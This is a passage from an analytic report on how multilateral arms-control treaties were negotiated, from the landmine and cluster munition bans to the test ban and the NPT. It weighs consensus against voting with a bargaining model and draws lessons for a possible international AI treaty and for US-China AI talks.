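The CCW's first review conference closed in Geneva on 3 May 1996 with a revised protocol that restricted landmines but did not ban them. *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (Maslen and Herby, 1998), written by two ICRC delegates to the final negotiations, counts more than 40 states that already supported a total ban. Canada invited the supporters to Ottawa to plan what to do next.

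Fifty states took part in that meeting, from 3 to 5 October 1996. According to Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022), they first had to endorse a draft declaration calling for urgent negotiations on a ban. In his closing speech, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, asked all governments to return before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. This surprised the governments present, and many people thought the new CCW protocol was the strictest agreement then possible. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Adoption of the Convention*, the treaty's official chronology, calls the process a "bold gamble". But the UN Secretary-General, the ICRC's president and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), a coalition of non-governmental organisations, immediately supported Axworthy.

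A core group formed around Canada that included Austria, Belgium, Germany, Mexico, Norway, the Philippines and South Africa. Austria drafted the treaty and circulated a first text in November. This draft banned the development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use of anti-personnel mines, and gave states one year to destroy their stocks and five years to clear mined land. In December the General Assembly voted, with ten abstentions and no votes against, to urge states to finish a treaty as soon as possible.

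Representatives of 111 governments discussed the Austrian text in Vienna from 12 to 14 February 1997. They were about evenly divided over whether to keep the word "primarily" in the definition of a mine. The CCW protocol covered only mines "primarily" designed to be set off by a person, so governments could argue that a mine with a second purpose was exempt. The most active governments came to favour a stricter definition, and Austria removed the word from its second draft in March.

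Germany hosted a meeting on verification alone in Bonn on 24 and 25 April. Some of the 121 countries there wanted detailed checks like those in other disarmament treaties. Others agreed with the ICRC that a clear ban mattered more and that arguments over inspections should not delay it. The meeting did not settle the question, and Austria had a third draft ready by mid-May.

At a meeting in Brussels from 24 to 27 June, 97 states signed a declaration that sent the Austrian draft to a final conference in Oslo and confirmed the end-of-year deadline. The press followed the Oslo conference closely. It opened on 1 September, the day after the death of Diana, Princess of Wales, who had campaigned against landmines. Delegates proposed at least 57 amendments, but Jakob Selebi, the South African ambassador who chaired the talks, finished before the three weeks were up, and the conference adopted the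 treaty on 18 September. That December, 121 states signed it in Ottawa, 14 months after Axworthy's speech.

### Who could vote at Oslo

Any state could attend the Oslo conference, but only those that had endorsed the Brussels Declaration could vote. The others attended as observers, as did the UN, the ICRC and the ICBL. A government therefore had to accept the aim of a complete ban before it could bargain over the details.

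This filter may have mattered more than the voting rule. Maslen and Herby count 156 states in Brussels, so the 97 that signed were 62% of those attending. If all 156 had voted in Oslo and every non-signatory had opposed the treaty, the signatories would have been seven votes short of two-thirds. Some non-signatories would probably have abstained or voted in favour, but the filter meant that supporters did not have to rely on this.

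Norway, as host, had proposed rules that allowed a two-thirds majority to decide when consensus failed. Because the Austrian draft was already the basis for the talks, this mostly protected the draft. A government that wanted an exception needed the support of two-thirds of those voting, so just over a third could block an attempt to weaken the ban in Oslo. In the CCW, by contrast, a single state can block a ban.

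### The American requests

The United States announced on 18 August, two weeks before the conference opened, that it would take part in full. According to Velin's (1997) report from the conference, *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process*, it asked to keep using mines in Korea, where it helped defend the South, and to keep an air-dropped weapon that mixed anti-tank and anti-personnel mines. It also wanted a right to leave the treaty if attacked, and a long period before the obligations applied.

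To save the weapon that combined anti-tank and anti-personnel mines, American delegates proposed reclassifying its anti-personnel mines as "anti-handling devices", which the draft treaty allowed. Such devices stop people from tampering with anti-tank mines. One negotiator compared the proposal to "painting the word 'dog' on the side of a cow".

Australia, Germany and Spain were willing to accept some of the requests. Canada's prime minister, Jean Chrétien, spoke to President Clinton by telephone about dropping every request except the long delay. The ICBL denounced this idea. Delegates also considered a transition period that any state could use, but the United States did not think it went far enough.

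The conference refused the American amendments partly because most delegations, especially those from badly mined countries, wanted a ban without exceptions. They had also rejected another state's request to use mines in exceptional circumstances. African states made up about a third of the full participants and stayed united, so the amendments could not win a two-thirds majority. Delegates also told Velin that Russia and China would not sign any clear ban in the foreseeable future, however much the conference weakened the text for the United States.

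The United States withdrew rather than force a vote that it expected to lose. The conference never voted on anything, and Selebi and his helpers could instead judge which positions had the most support.

Not everyone thought the result was worth what was given up for it. A senior source told Velin that the rules on definition and verification "cut the line to Russia, China and India" and set a bad precedent by being too loose. The treaty does depend heavily on states reporting honestly about themselves. That is easier to accept for landmines than for some other weapons, because mines laid in breach of the treaty tend to leave victims and physical evidence.

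### Cluster munitions in 2007 and 2008

Ten years later Norway used the same method. Israel had dropped large numbers of cluster munitions on Lebanon in the summer of 2006, and that November the CCW's third review conference could not agree to negotiate on them. On the conference's last day, Norway announced that it would start its own process. Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Peru joined it in a core group.

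| | Landmines | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|
| First conference | Ottawa, Oct 1996 | Oslo, Feb 2007 |
| Declaration required for the final talks | Brussels, Jun 1997 | Wellington, Feb 2008 |
| Final conference | Oslo, Sep 1997 | Dublin, May 2008 |
| First conference to adoption | 11 months | 15 months |
| Vote needed | no | no |

In Oslo in February 2007, 46 states agreed to conclude a treaty on cluster munitions by the end of 2008. More than 100 states attended the later meetings in Lima, Vienna and Wellington, and 107 adopted the convention in Dublin on 30 May 2008. The UN Development Programme helped run a Norwegian fund that paid for delegates from poorer countries to attend.

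The core group kept tighter control of the text than a UN committee would. It wrote the drafts, revised them after each conference and did not put disputed wording in square brackets. A delegation that objected therefore had to persuade the core group or find support for an amendment, and could not keep a weaker option in the text just by asking.

The United States, Russia and China stayed away, but the United States still had some influence through its allies, who wanted to keep fighting alongside American troops. When Canada ratified the earlier landmine treaty, it declared that its soldiers would not break the treaty merely by taking part in a UN operation in which another country used mines. Article 21 of the cluster convention addresses the same problem by letting parties carry out joint operations with states that still have the weapon.

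### Why these processes worked

Human Rights Watch wrote its 2022 report with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic to persuade governments to move the autonomous weapons talks out of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The report examines the landmine, cluster munitions and nuclear ban negotiations and identifies four features that helped all three.

One feature is a common purpose. States that have already agreed on the goal can start on the details and have little reason to obstruct the procedure. Another is voting, which the report says encourages compromise even if nobody calls a vote, because no government can count on a veto. A third is clear deadlines, which kept the talks moving, and all three produced a treaty within 15 months. The last is the inclusion of a wide range of states, survivors and outside organisations. At least four governments had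 a campaigner on their official delegation in Oslo in 1997. The landmine treaty's provisions on helping victims were missing from the first three Austrian drafts and owe a lot to the ICBL.

The United States left the Oslo conference because it would have lost a vote, which supports the point about voting. But all three cases are successes, so the survivorship problem applies here too. The features are also hard to separate, because governments that want the same thing will find it easier to set a deadline, meet it and accept a voting rule. A common purpose may therefore explain much of the effect of the other features.

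Requiring states to endorse a ban before they can vote also conflicts with inclusivity, because the conference will mainly include states that want one. Human Rights Watch more or less accepts this when it says the nuclear powers' absence removed opposition to ambitious provisions in the nuclear ban.

It may still be worth including the public in the process. A group of mostly rich governments negotiated the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement outside the existing organisations and largely in secret. The agreement drew street protests, and the European Parliament later rejected it.

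### The states that stayed out

Critics usually object that these treaties bind the countries that matter least. China, Russia and the United States have joined neither. Human Rights Watch replies that more than half of the countries with stocks of cluster munitions took part in the process to ban them, as did two-thirds of the producers and users. This fairly answers the claim that only uninvolved countries took part, but the figures measure shares of countries rather than of weapons, and the three absent powers had some of the largest arsenals.

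Its other reply is that a strong treaty influences states that haven't joined it by making a weapon shameful. Maslen and Herby made a similar argument in 1998. Two major powers voted against the 1899 ban on expanding bullets, and some states took decades to ratify the 1925 ban on poison gas, yet most states came to respect both.

There is good evidence that the landmine and cluster munition conventions worked in the countries that joined them. By 2022 parties to the landmine convention had destroyed more than 55 million mines, and parties to the cluster munition convention had destroyed 99% of their declared stocks. There were no reports that any party to the latter had used cluster munitions since the convention was adopted. Some of these states might have given up the weapons anyway, but many would probably have kept their old stocks in storage.

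The evidence that the treaties influence countries outside them is mixed. Human Rights Watch, which campaigned for both bans, says that many of the 47 non-members with cluster munitions are phasing them out. The United States has hardly used anti-personnel mines since 1991, but it had stopped exporting them by 1992, so its restraint began before the mine ban treaty. In 2014 it adopted most of that treaty's rules as national policy, except in Korea. It dropped the policy in 2020, restored it in 2022 and then agreed to send mines to Ukraine in 2024. Russia has used both anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions on a large scale in Ukraine since 2022. Stigma seems to have had some effect on the United States, which had little need for mines, but very little on Russia, which is fighting a major war.

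Russia's conduct has also affected the treaties' members. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving the landmine treaty, and all five had left by February 2026. Finland had attended the Oslo talks only as an observer, asked there for much more time to destroy its mines, and did not join until 2012. Lithuania also left the cluster convention in March 2025. Withdrawal from the landmine treaty does not take effect while the withdrawing country is at war, so Ukraine declared that it was suspending the treaty instead.

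The gains from 25 years of mine clearance remain, but these withdrawals show that members may leave a treaty if a dangerous neighbour never joined it. This is a problem for any treaty that leaves out the strongest states.

The coalition treaties may also have made agreement in the CCW harder. In 2011 the United States and others supported a CCW protocol that would have banned only cluster munitions made before 1980. About 50 states, many of them already committed to the full ban, rejected it as too weak, and the talks collapsed. This left the large military powers with no new treaty limits on the weapon. Whether rejecting the protocol was a mistake depends on how much of their old stock those powers would have scrapped anyway.

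### When a few states host the technology

The landmine treaty could do a great deal of good even if the United States and other countries with the largest armies stayed out, because each new party brought a benefit. Mozambique and Angola, for example, were among the most heavily mined countries in the world, and both could clear their own land with help from other members.

Nearly all frontier AI developers are in the United States and China. Without those two countries, the hypothetical reporting clause would achieve little, and a dangerous model built outside the treaty could still harm people in member countries. When negotiators in Oslo refused the exceptions the United States wanted, their treaty went without one important member. Refusing such exceptions in an AI negotiation might defeat most of the treaty's purpose.

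The entry declaration would also be harder to write. If it committed states to strict limits, the United States and China would probably not sign. If it were vague enough for them to sign, it would no longer guarantee a common purpose, and the talks might resemble those in the CCW.

A coalition would still have some ways to influence outsiders. Its members could require any company that sells AI services in their countries to report its large training runs, wherever they take place. They could also restrict supplies, such as the machines used to print the most advanced chips, whose only manufacturer is based in the Netherlands. The Montreal Protocol put similar pressure on countries outside it by restricting trade with them in chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

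A coalition's market rules would work best if its members included large markets and important suppliers, so who joins matters more than how many join. The rules would not cover models that a developer or an army keeps for its own use, and members would have to be ready for retaliation. A standalone process therefore looks more promising for rules on selling and using AI than for limits on developing it.

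Autonomous weapons fall somewhere in between. Many countries can build or buy armed drones, so a treaty among willing states could change what many armies do.

### Autonomous weapons since 21 November 2026

Campaigners called for a new forum on the day the Geneva conference ended. Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) is subtitled "We must take the issue elsewhere", and Løvold came to the same conclusion. Human Rights Watch had recommended either a standalone process or one started by the General Assembly. But as of early December, no government appears to have offered to host talks or proposed a date.

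A government that did so would start with more support than Axworthy had in October 1996, when only about 50 countries publicly supported a landmine ban. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports Stop Killer Robots' count of 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and about a dozen against.

A coalition process also has an obvious core group. Of the seven states that proposed a one-year negotiation, Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Mexico helped to lead the landmine process, and New Zealand helped to lead the one on cluster munitions. But the seven proposed holding that negotiation inside the CCW. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Brazilian diplomat who told Politico that the states in favour of rules softened their position in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. Governments that had this fear may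 be slow to abandon the mandate they got.

Some of the militarily significant countries that joined the earlier bans are also less keen on binding rules for autonomous weapons. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain and Japan, which joined both treaties, were among those resisting such rules. Germany, a member of the landmine core group, preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol, and France wanted a document with both binding and non-binding parts.

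The CCW's new mandate gives hesitant governments a reason to wait until 2028, but it does not require them to. Human Rights Watch pointed out in 2022 that states can negotiate elsewhere while the CCW continues, and that the CCW's guiding principles describe it as "an appropriate framework" for the subject, not the only one. The experts' report of September 2026 could provide material for a first draft, but drafters would have to add the prohibitions it leaves out.

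If a foreign minister repeated Axworthy's challenge in January 2027 and other governments kept to the same 14-month schedule, they could sign a treaty in March 2028, before the CCW's parties meet to consider their experts' report.

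## Treaties drafted first by the major powers

The few states that have a technology can agree on a treaty text among themselves and then open it to everyone else. The nuclear powers made the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 this way, and the United States and the Soviet Union used a looser version of the method for the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. By contrast, the governments that banned landmines wrote the treaty they wanted, and the United States did not join.

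### Ten days in Moscow

The United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union had been negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests since 1958, and underground tests were the main obstacle. An underground explosion shakes the earth much as an earthquake does, so the Western governments wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Soviet leaders suspected that the inspectors would be spies. In December 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered two or three visits a year. The United States reduced its demand to seven, and neither side compromised further.

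The idea of leaving out underground tests was already several years old. In April 1959 President Eisenhower suggested starting with a ban on tests in the atmosphere. President Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered such a ban without international inspectors in September 1961, and their governments submitted a complete draft in Geneva in August 1962. The Soviet Union turned down all these offers. On 2 July 1963, Khrushchev said publicly that he would accept a partial ban. When the negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July, they already agreed on what the treaty would cover and had a Western draft that was almost a year old.

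The negotiators spent much of the next ten days on side issues. The Americans wanted a clause that let a party withdraw, which they got, and an exemption for peaceful explosions, such as blasting canals, which they gave up. The negotiators also needed a way for East Germany to join without American recognition, so they let each government choose whether to sign in Moscow, London or Washington. Khrushchev also wanted a non-aggression pact between the two alliances, but the Western side promised only to discuss it with its allies.

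The Moscow meeting is good evidence that three governments can finish a treaty in ten days once they want the same thing and already have a draft. It gives little indication of how quickly they could have written one from scratch.

More than 100 other governments signed within a few months, without any chance to change the wording. They still cannot easily change it, because an amendment needs the votes of a majority of the parties, including all three original ones. In January 1991 the parties held a conference on extending the treaty to underground tests, but the United States and Britain blocked the extension.

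Leaving out underground tests also allowed testing to continue. Most of the roughly 2,000 nuclear tests in history took place after 1963, and nearly all of those were underground. The treaty that would ban them is still not in force, 63 years after the negotiators in Moscow put the question aside.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1965 the United States and the Soviet Union put forward rival drafts of a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. They disagreed mainly about West Germany. The United States was considering a NATO nuclear fleet with crews from several allied countries, and its draft would have allowed one, while the Soviet draft ruled it out. American and Soviet officials settled this privately in late 1966. The United States gave up the fleet, and the Soviet Union did not insist on banning American weapons kept under American control on allied soil.

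On 24 August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted separate but identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the disarmament committee in Geneva, which they chaired together. Article III, on inspections, was blank. West Germany, Italy and their neighbours already had a joint inspection system through Euratom, the European nuclear energy community, and did not want to hand that work over to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

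Unlike the signatories of the test ban, other states then had a real chance to bargain:

| Subject | Draft of August 1967 | Treaty of June 1968 | Main supporters of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disarmament | an aim in the preamble | a duty to negotiate in good faith | Mexico and other non-aligned states |
| Duration | unlimited | 25 years, then a decision by the parties | Italy |
| Inspections | blank | agreements with the IAEA, made alone or jointly | Euratom members |
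| Reviews | one conference after five years | further conferences every five years if most parties ask | Sweden |

The superpowers also strengthened the promise of help with civilian nuclear power. But they did not reopen the first two articles, which stop nuclear powers from passing on weapons and other parties from acquiring them. India wanted the same treaty to set firm limits on the nuclear powers too, but it did not get those limits. The General Assembly endorsed the text on 12 June 1968 by 95 votes to four, with 21 abstentions, including India's.

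The two superpowers needed two years to agree on a common draft, and the other states needed nine and a half months to amend and approve it. Measured only from August 1967, this would be one of the faster negotiations of its time.

### What made the final stages quick

Few governments had to agree. Three had to in Moscow, and the British and Americans had mostly coordinated their positions beforehand. The committee in Geneva had 17 active members, but a delegation that wanted a change had to persuade only two governments.

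The test ban also needed no inspectors. An explosion in the atmosphere scatters radioactive debris that other countries can collect with aircraft, which is how the United States had detected the first Soviet bomb in 1949. Arms negotiators call such methods "national technical means" because each country can use them without the other's permission. The Non-Proliferation Treaty could not rely on them, because other countries can't tell from a distance where all of a reactor's plutonium goes. Negotiators took almost five more months to fill in the blank article on inspections, and governments did not finish the standard inspection agreement until 1971.

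It also helped that both treaties placed few limits on the governments that drafted them. The Partial Test Ban Treaty let the nuclear powers keep developing weapons through underground tests, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty mostly restricted other countries. This may be the most important reason for caution in treating the two treaties as precedents.

An AI treaty would meet the first of these conditions if the United States and China drafted it. Detection would be harder. Satellite images can show a large data centre and help analysts estimate its power use, but they can't show whether its computers are training a new model or answering customers' questions. A government could not reliably check compliance with the hypothetical reporting clause from outside, so the treaty would probably need inspections or a technical way to verify what the chips had done.

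The remaining option is a treaty with a narrower scope. The two governments could follow the 1963 example by agreeing to report serious accidents and leaving limits on training for later, or the 1968 example by agreeing to keep dangerous models away from terrorists and other states. Either agreement would be easier than restraining their own companies, but could leave those restraints unsettled for decades.

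### American and Chinese talks on AI

As of early December 2026, the two governments have agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to warn each other about serious incidents. They have not announced any plan to draft a treaty.

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. After a gap, Trump and Xi agreed to start new safety talks at their Beijing summit in May 2026, as Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. The first session took place in September, as part of the eighth round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

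Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The Chinese list of results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes an AI dialogue on "risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The American version is almost the same, but it calls the technology "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House also said both sides had agreed to use this term, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The two governments are probably some way from identical treaty drafts, since they did not use the same name for the technology even in a one-paragraph announcement.

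Neither government has said publicly which incidents would trigger an alert. In mid-November it was also unclear who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposed an agenda in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* after speaking to someone close to the Chinese negotiators. The two sides would first agree on what counts as a major risk. They would then settle which incidents to report, how soon and in what detail, and what should happen if one side failed to report. These points are close to what a treaty clause would contain, though the agenda is not an official Chinese proposal.

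The US describes the dialogue more modestly. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides expected to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In an interview the next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", but he also described the agreement as covering only a "major military operation" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The first wording would cover a drone choosing a target, while the second might cover only the order to start a campaign. The Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S.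 relations* (Xiong, 2026), mentions no military agreement and reports Xi saying more generally that AI should always remain under human control. Neither side has explained how the military understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

Trump and Xi sound quite different on binding limits. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen, he opposed global regulation that could "control or stifle" AI, in the words of EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In July, Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards. But shared rules need not be binding, and China does not appear to have offered a legal limit on its own developers, so the practical gap between the two governments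 may be smaller than the speeches suggest.

It is not clear whether the November session of the dialogue took place. Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (24 November 2026) still described it as scheduled for that month, and neither government seems to have published results since. The article argues that an incident channel helps only after something goes wrong, so the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

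Some people have compared the incident channel to the Cold War hotline, which Washington and Moscow agreed on in June 1963, five weeks before they finished the test ban. An AI treaty might not follow as quickly, because Washington and Moscow had by then been negotiating the ban for almost five years and had a draft, while the American and Chinese governments have had only a few meetings about AI.

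### Objections to starting with two governments

Other states would have little say in rules that affected them. China itself made this complaint in 1963, when it denounced the test ban as a fraud meant to protect the nuclear monopoly of the three powers that wrote it. It tested its first bomb the following year and continued testing in the atmosphere until 1980. France also refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere until 1974. India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considers discriminatory, and tested a nuclear device in 1974. A technology led by only two countries may later be led by five, and the newcomers may not feel bound by a treaty they did not help write.

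States that do join can also come to resent the bargain. Many parties without nuclear weapons think the nuclear powers have neglected their duty to negotiate disarmament, and this frustration helped produce the nuclear ban treaty of 2017. If the United States and China wrote rules that kept advanced AI from others while their own companies continued to develop it, they could expect a similar reaction.

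Drafting by the major powers first also depends on relations between two governments, which can deteriorate for reasons unrelated to the treaty. After Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968, the US Senate put off its vote on the Non-Proliferation Treaty until the following March, and the superpowers postponed their first talks on limiting strategic weapons by more than a year.

Relations between the United States and China could easily suffer a similar shock. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in data centres abroad. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) name these restrictions, an unfinished tariff deal and shifting politics in Washington as threats to the détente. Because the first AI session took place within the trade talks, a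 tariff dispute could also interrupt the AI dialogue. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, is more hopeful, and in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) sees the emphasis on working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability depend less on the two leaders.

A treaty in force may be more durable than the talks that produced it. The Partial Test Ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty both outlived the Soviet Union. By contrast, the bilateral US-Soviet treaty of 1987 on intermediate-range missiles ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of violating it. These are only three cases, and the treaties differ in other ways. Still, a government that leaves a treaty with more than 100 members has to justify its withdrawal to all of them. That is a reason to open a bilateral treaty to other countries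 soon after the text is agreed.

A treaty without the United States and China would not cover most frontier AI, which gives supporters of this route a strong reply to all the objections. Both governments therefore have to accept the text, but it doesn't follow that they should write all of it, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests they might not be able to.

The superpowers made concessions in 1967 and 1968 because they needed the signatures of countries that could have built nuclear weapons, such as West Germany, Italy and Sweden. In an AI negotiation, countries that supply chipmaking equipment or host large data centres would have some of the same leverage. They would need to use it before the United States and China settled the core of the text, since the superpowers refused to reopen that part in the nuclear talks.

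## Consensus and voting

When two governments negotiate a treaty, either can block it by refusing to agree. At a larger conference, the rules of procedure determine how many governments have a veto. Consensus gives one to every participant, even those whose membership would matter little to the treaty, while voting removes the veto, at least formally.

### How the rules count opponents

Suppose that 150 states attend a conference. At the end, 90 want to adopt the text, 40 are against it and 20 would abstain.

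Under a simple majority rule, the text passes if more states vote for it than against it, so 90 votes to 40 is enough. It also passes under a two-thirds rule, but more narrowly. Abstentions normally don't count under conference rules, so the text needs two-thirds of 130 votes, or 87. If six of the abstaining states voted against it instead, it would need 91 votes and fail by one.

Unanimity requires every participant to agree, so the text fails. Consensus is a little easier to reach, because the 20 doubtful states could stay silent, and so could the 40 opponents if they did not want to be seen blocking a popular treaty. But any one of them could still block the treaty, so the rule favours governments that don't mind standing alone, which are often powerful or already isolated.

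Article 9(2) of the United Nations convention on the law of treaties lets two-thirds of the states at a conference replace the default two-thirds rule with consensus. Consensus gives every state a veto, which may be hard to take back. The Conference on Disarmament, for example, could drop its consensus rule only if every member agreed.

The General Assembly follows its own rules when it adopts a treaty. It decides most questions by a simple majority and important ones, such as those on peace and security, by a two-thirds majority.

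Many conferences seek consensus first and vote only if that fails. The conference on the law of the sea worked this way from 1973. Governments agreed not to vote on substance until they had exhausted all efforts at consensus, and the president could postpone a vote for up to ten days while delegates tried again. They kept to this until April 1982, when the United States, unhappy with the rules on seabed mining, asked for a vote on the whole convention and lost by 130 to four, with 17 abstentions.

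The possibility of a vote can push opponents to compromise even if nobody calls one, as it did at the landmine conference in Oslo. Supporters also have a reason to make concessions, because an outvoted state does not have to join the treaty.

### A model of delay

*Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2025) proposes that unanimity might cause delay, even when every party wants a deal, because parties deliberately limit their own ability to compromise. A government can announce a demand so publicly that backing down would be embarrassing, or send delegates whose instructions leave no room for compromise. Sometimes the commitment fails, for example because new evidence gives the government an excuse to reconsider.

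In the model, several parties divide something of fixed value, say 100. Each round has four steps:

1. Every party announces the smallest share it will accept.
2. Each announcement sticks with probability p, independently of the others. A party whose announcement fails is free to accept less.
3. One party, chosen at random, proposes a division.
4. The parties vote. Anyone whose announcement stuck must reject an offer below it.

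If the proposal fails, the parties start a new round with new announcements, and the delay costs them part of the value.

Suppose there are three parties, p is 0.5, and a deal is worth 100 but loses 10% of its value with each round of delay. Under unanimity there is always an equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no party can gain by changing only its own) where every party makes the highest demand that could ever succeed, which here is 45.5. A party that expects these tactics to continue values another round at 27.3, so two flexible parties will each accept 27.3 and leave 45.5 for a third whose announcement stuck. If two announcements stick, the demands total 91 and the remaining party would get only 9. It prefers to wait, so there is no deal.

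No party gains by lowering its demand. If another party holds firm at 45.5, a party would have to lower its own demand to 27.3 to make a deal possible. It can expect 27.3 from waiting anyway, so it would give up its chance of 45.5 and get nothing in return.

The parties therefore agree only if at most one announcement sticks. With n parties, the chance of this in any round is

np(1 − p)^(n−1) + (1 − p)^n

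The first term is the chance that exactly one announcement sticks, and the second is the chance that none does. With p at 0.5, the results are:

| Parties | Chance of agreement per round | Expected rounds | Lowest p at which immediate agreement is also an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 2 | 63% |
| 5 | 19% | 5 | 82% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 93 | 92% |

If each round were a UN session and three were held a year, ten parties would need about 31 years to reach a deal. At a cost of 10% per round, the delay would destroy about 90% of the deal's value.

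These figures depend on whether the party making the proposal is still bound by its own announcement. In an earlier draft, *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, Miettinen and Vanberg (2023) assumed that it was not. That raises the chances of agreement to 75%, 31% and 2%, and cuts the expected wait for ten parties to 51 rounds. Nobody can tell which assumption is closer to a real conference, so the steep rise in delay with the number of parties is more informative than any of the figures.

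The last column of the table shows that unanimity does not always cause delay. The parties can also agree at once if each asks for an equal share, provided that nobody expects to gain by asking for more. A party gains by asking for more when someone else's announcement fails and leaves a surplus to claim. If announcements rarely fail, a party that asks for more is likely to lose the deal. But the aggressive equilibrium still exists in these cases, so the parties could end up in either equilibrium.

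### Why losing the veto ends the delay

Miettinen and Vanberg find that the parties agree in the first round under any rule short of unanimity, even one that requires the consent of all but one party.

The reason is that a proposer can leave someone out. With three parties and two votes needed, the proposer has to satisfy only one of the others and will choose whichever demands less. If both demand 45, either can ensure it is chosen by asking for 44. The other then has a reason to ask for 43, and so on, until neither demands more than it could expect from waiting. In the example, the proposer gets 70, one party gets 30 and the other gets nothing.

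The all-but-one rule removes delay by making one party expendable, and that party may do very badly. This is harmless in Miettinen and Vanberg's model because each party is equally likely to be left out and the total value is the same whoever it is. They acknowledge that majority decisions can harm those who vote against them, which their model leaves out. They suggest the rule as a compromise for the European Union, since no single member could block a decision but any two could still block it together.

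More frequent meetings might also help. Suppose half of all announced positions collapse within six months. In equilibrium, ten parties that met twice a year could not all agree at once, but ten that met every three weeks could, because few positions would collapse between meetings and a greedy demand would seldom succeed. The parties would have to make fresh commitments before each meeting, and governments that need cabinet approval for new instructions may be unable to do so.

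### Testing the model against real talks

Some disputes fit the model well. NATO admits a new member only if every existing member agrees. Finland and Sweden applied in May 2022, Turkey publicly set conditions, and Hungary also delayed its approval. Finland joined in April 2023 and Sweden in March 2024. Miettinen and Vanberg also point out that the World Trade Organization and the European Union became deadlocked after taking in more members. That is weaker evidence, because newer members also brought different interests, which the model does not account for.

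Experts from 62 states agreed by consensus on two nuclear accident conventions within four weeks in 1986, although the aggressive equilibrium with 62 parties and p at 0.5 gives practically no chance of agreement within a human lifetime. Negotiators also reached the Paris Agreement by consensus among nearly all the world's governments. As earlier cases suggest, states often bargain in groups, which reduces the number of separate demands. The states in these negotiations were also not dividing a fixed sum. A duty to warn neighbours about an accident can benefit every state, and negotiators can add subjects to increase the value of a deal or drop subjects that divide them.

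The model also assumes that every party prefers some deal to none. Pakistan seems to prefer no treaty on fissile material to one that does not cover India's stocks, and Russia resisted any mandate to negotiate on autonomous weapons in November 2026. Such a government can use a veto to prevent any treaty, so in these cases the model understates the drawbacks of requiring unanimity.

The assumption that any party is replaceable is the most serious problem for AI. Suppose a treaty among ten states is worth 100 with the United States and 20 without it. If the other nine outvote the United States and lose its participation, they have only 20 to share, so they would do better to offer it large concessions. The United States therefore keeps an effective veto under any voting rule. The same would be true of China if the treaty could not work without it.

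Voting could still help, because it would remove the vetoes of the other eight. The outcome would then depend mainly on two governments. Miettinen and Vanberg find that immediate agreement between two parties is an equilibrium as long as announcements remain binding at least a third of the time. A voting rule may therefore help an AI treaty more by stopping minor participants from holding it up than by putting pressure on the leading AI powers.

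Experiments can test decision rules more directly. *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026) had AI agents vote on proposed changes. When their interests conflicted, majority rule led to a change in 15 of 24 cases and unanimity in only two. Both of the unanimous changes benefited everyone, and unanimity reduced harmful exclusion by about 42 percentage points. Language models have no voters or armies, so the result is weak evidence about governments, but it does show that requiring unanimity can prevent agreement, a drawback that the bargaining model leaves out.

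### The test ban in 1996

States can sometimes escape a veto by taking a finished text to another forum, as they did with the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. After more than two years of talks in the Conference on Disarmament, the Dutch chairman, Jaap Ramaker, presented a final draft in June 1996. According to UNODA's *History of the Treaty*, an overwhelming majority of members were ready to support it.

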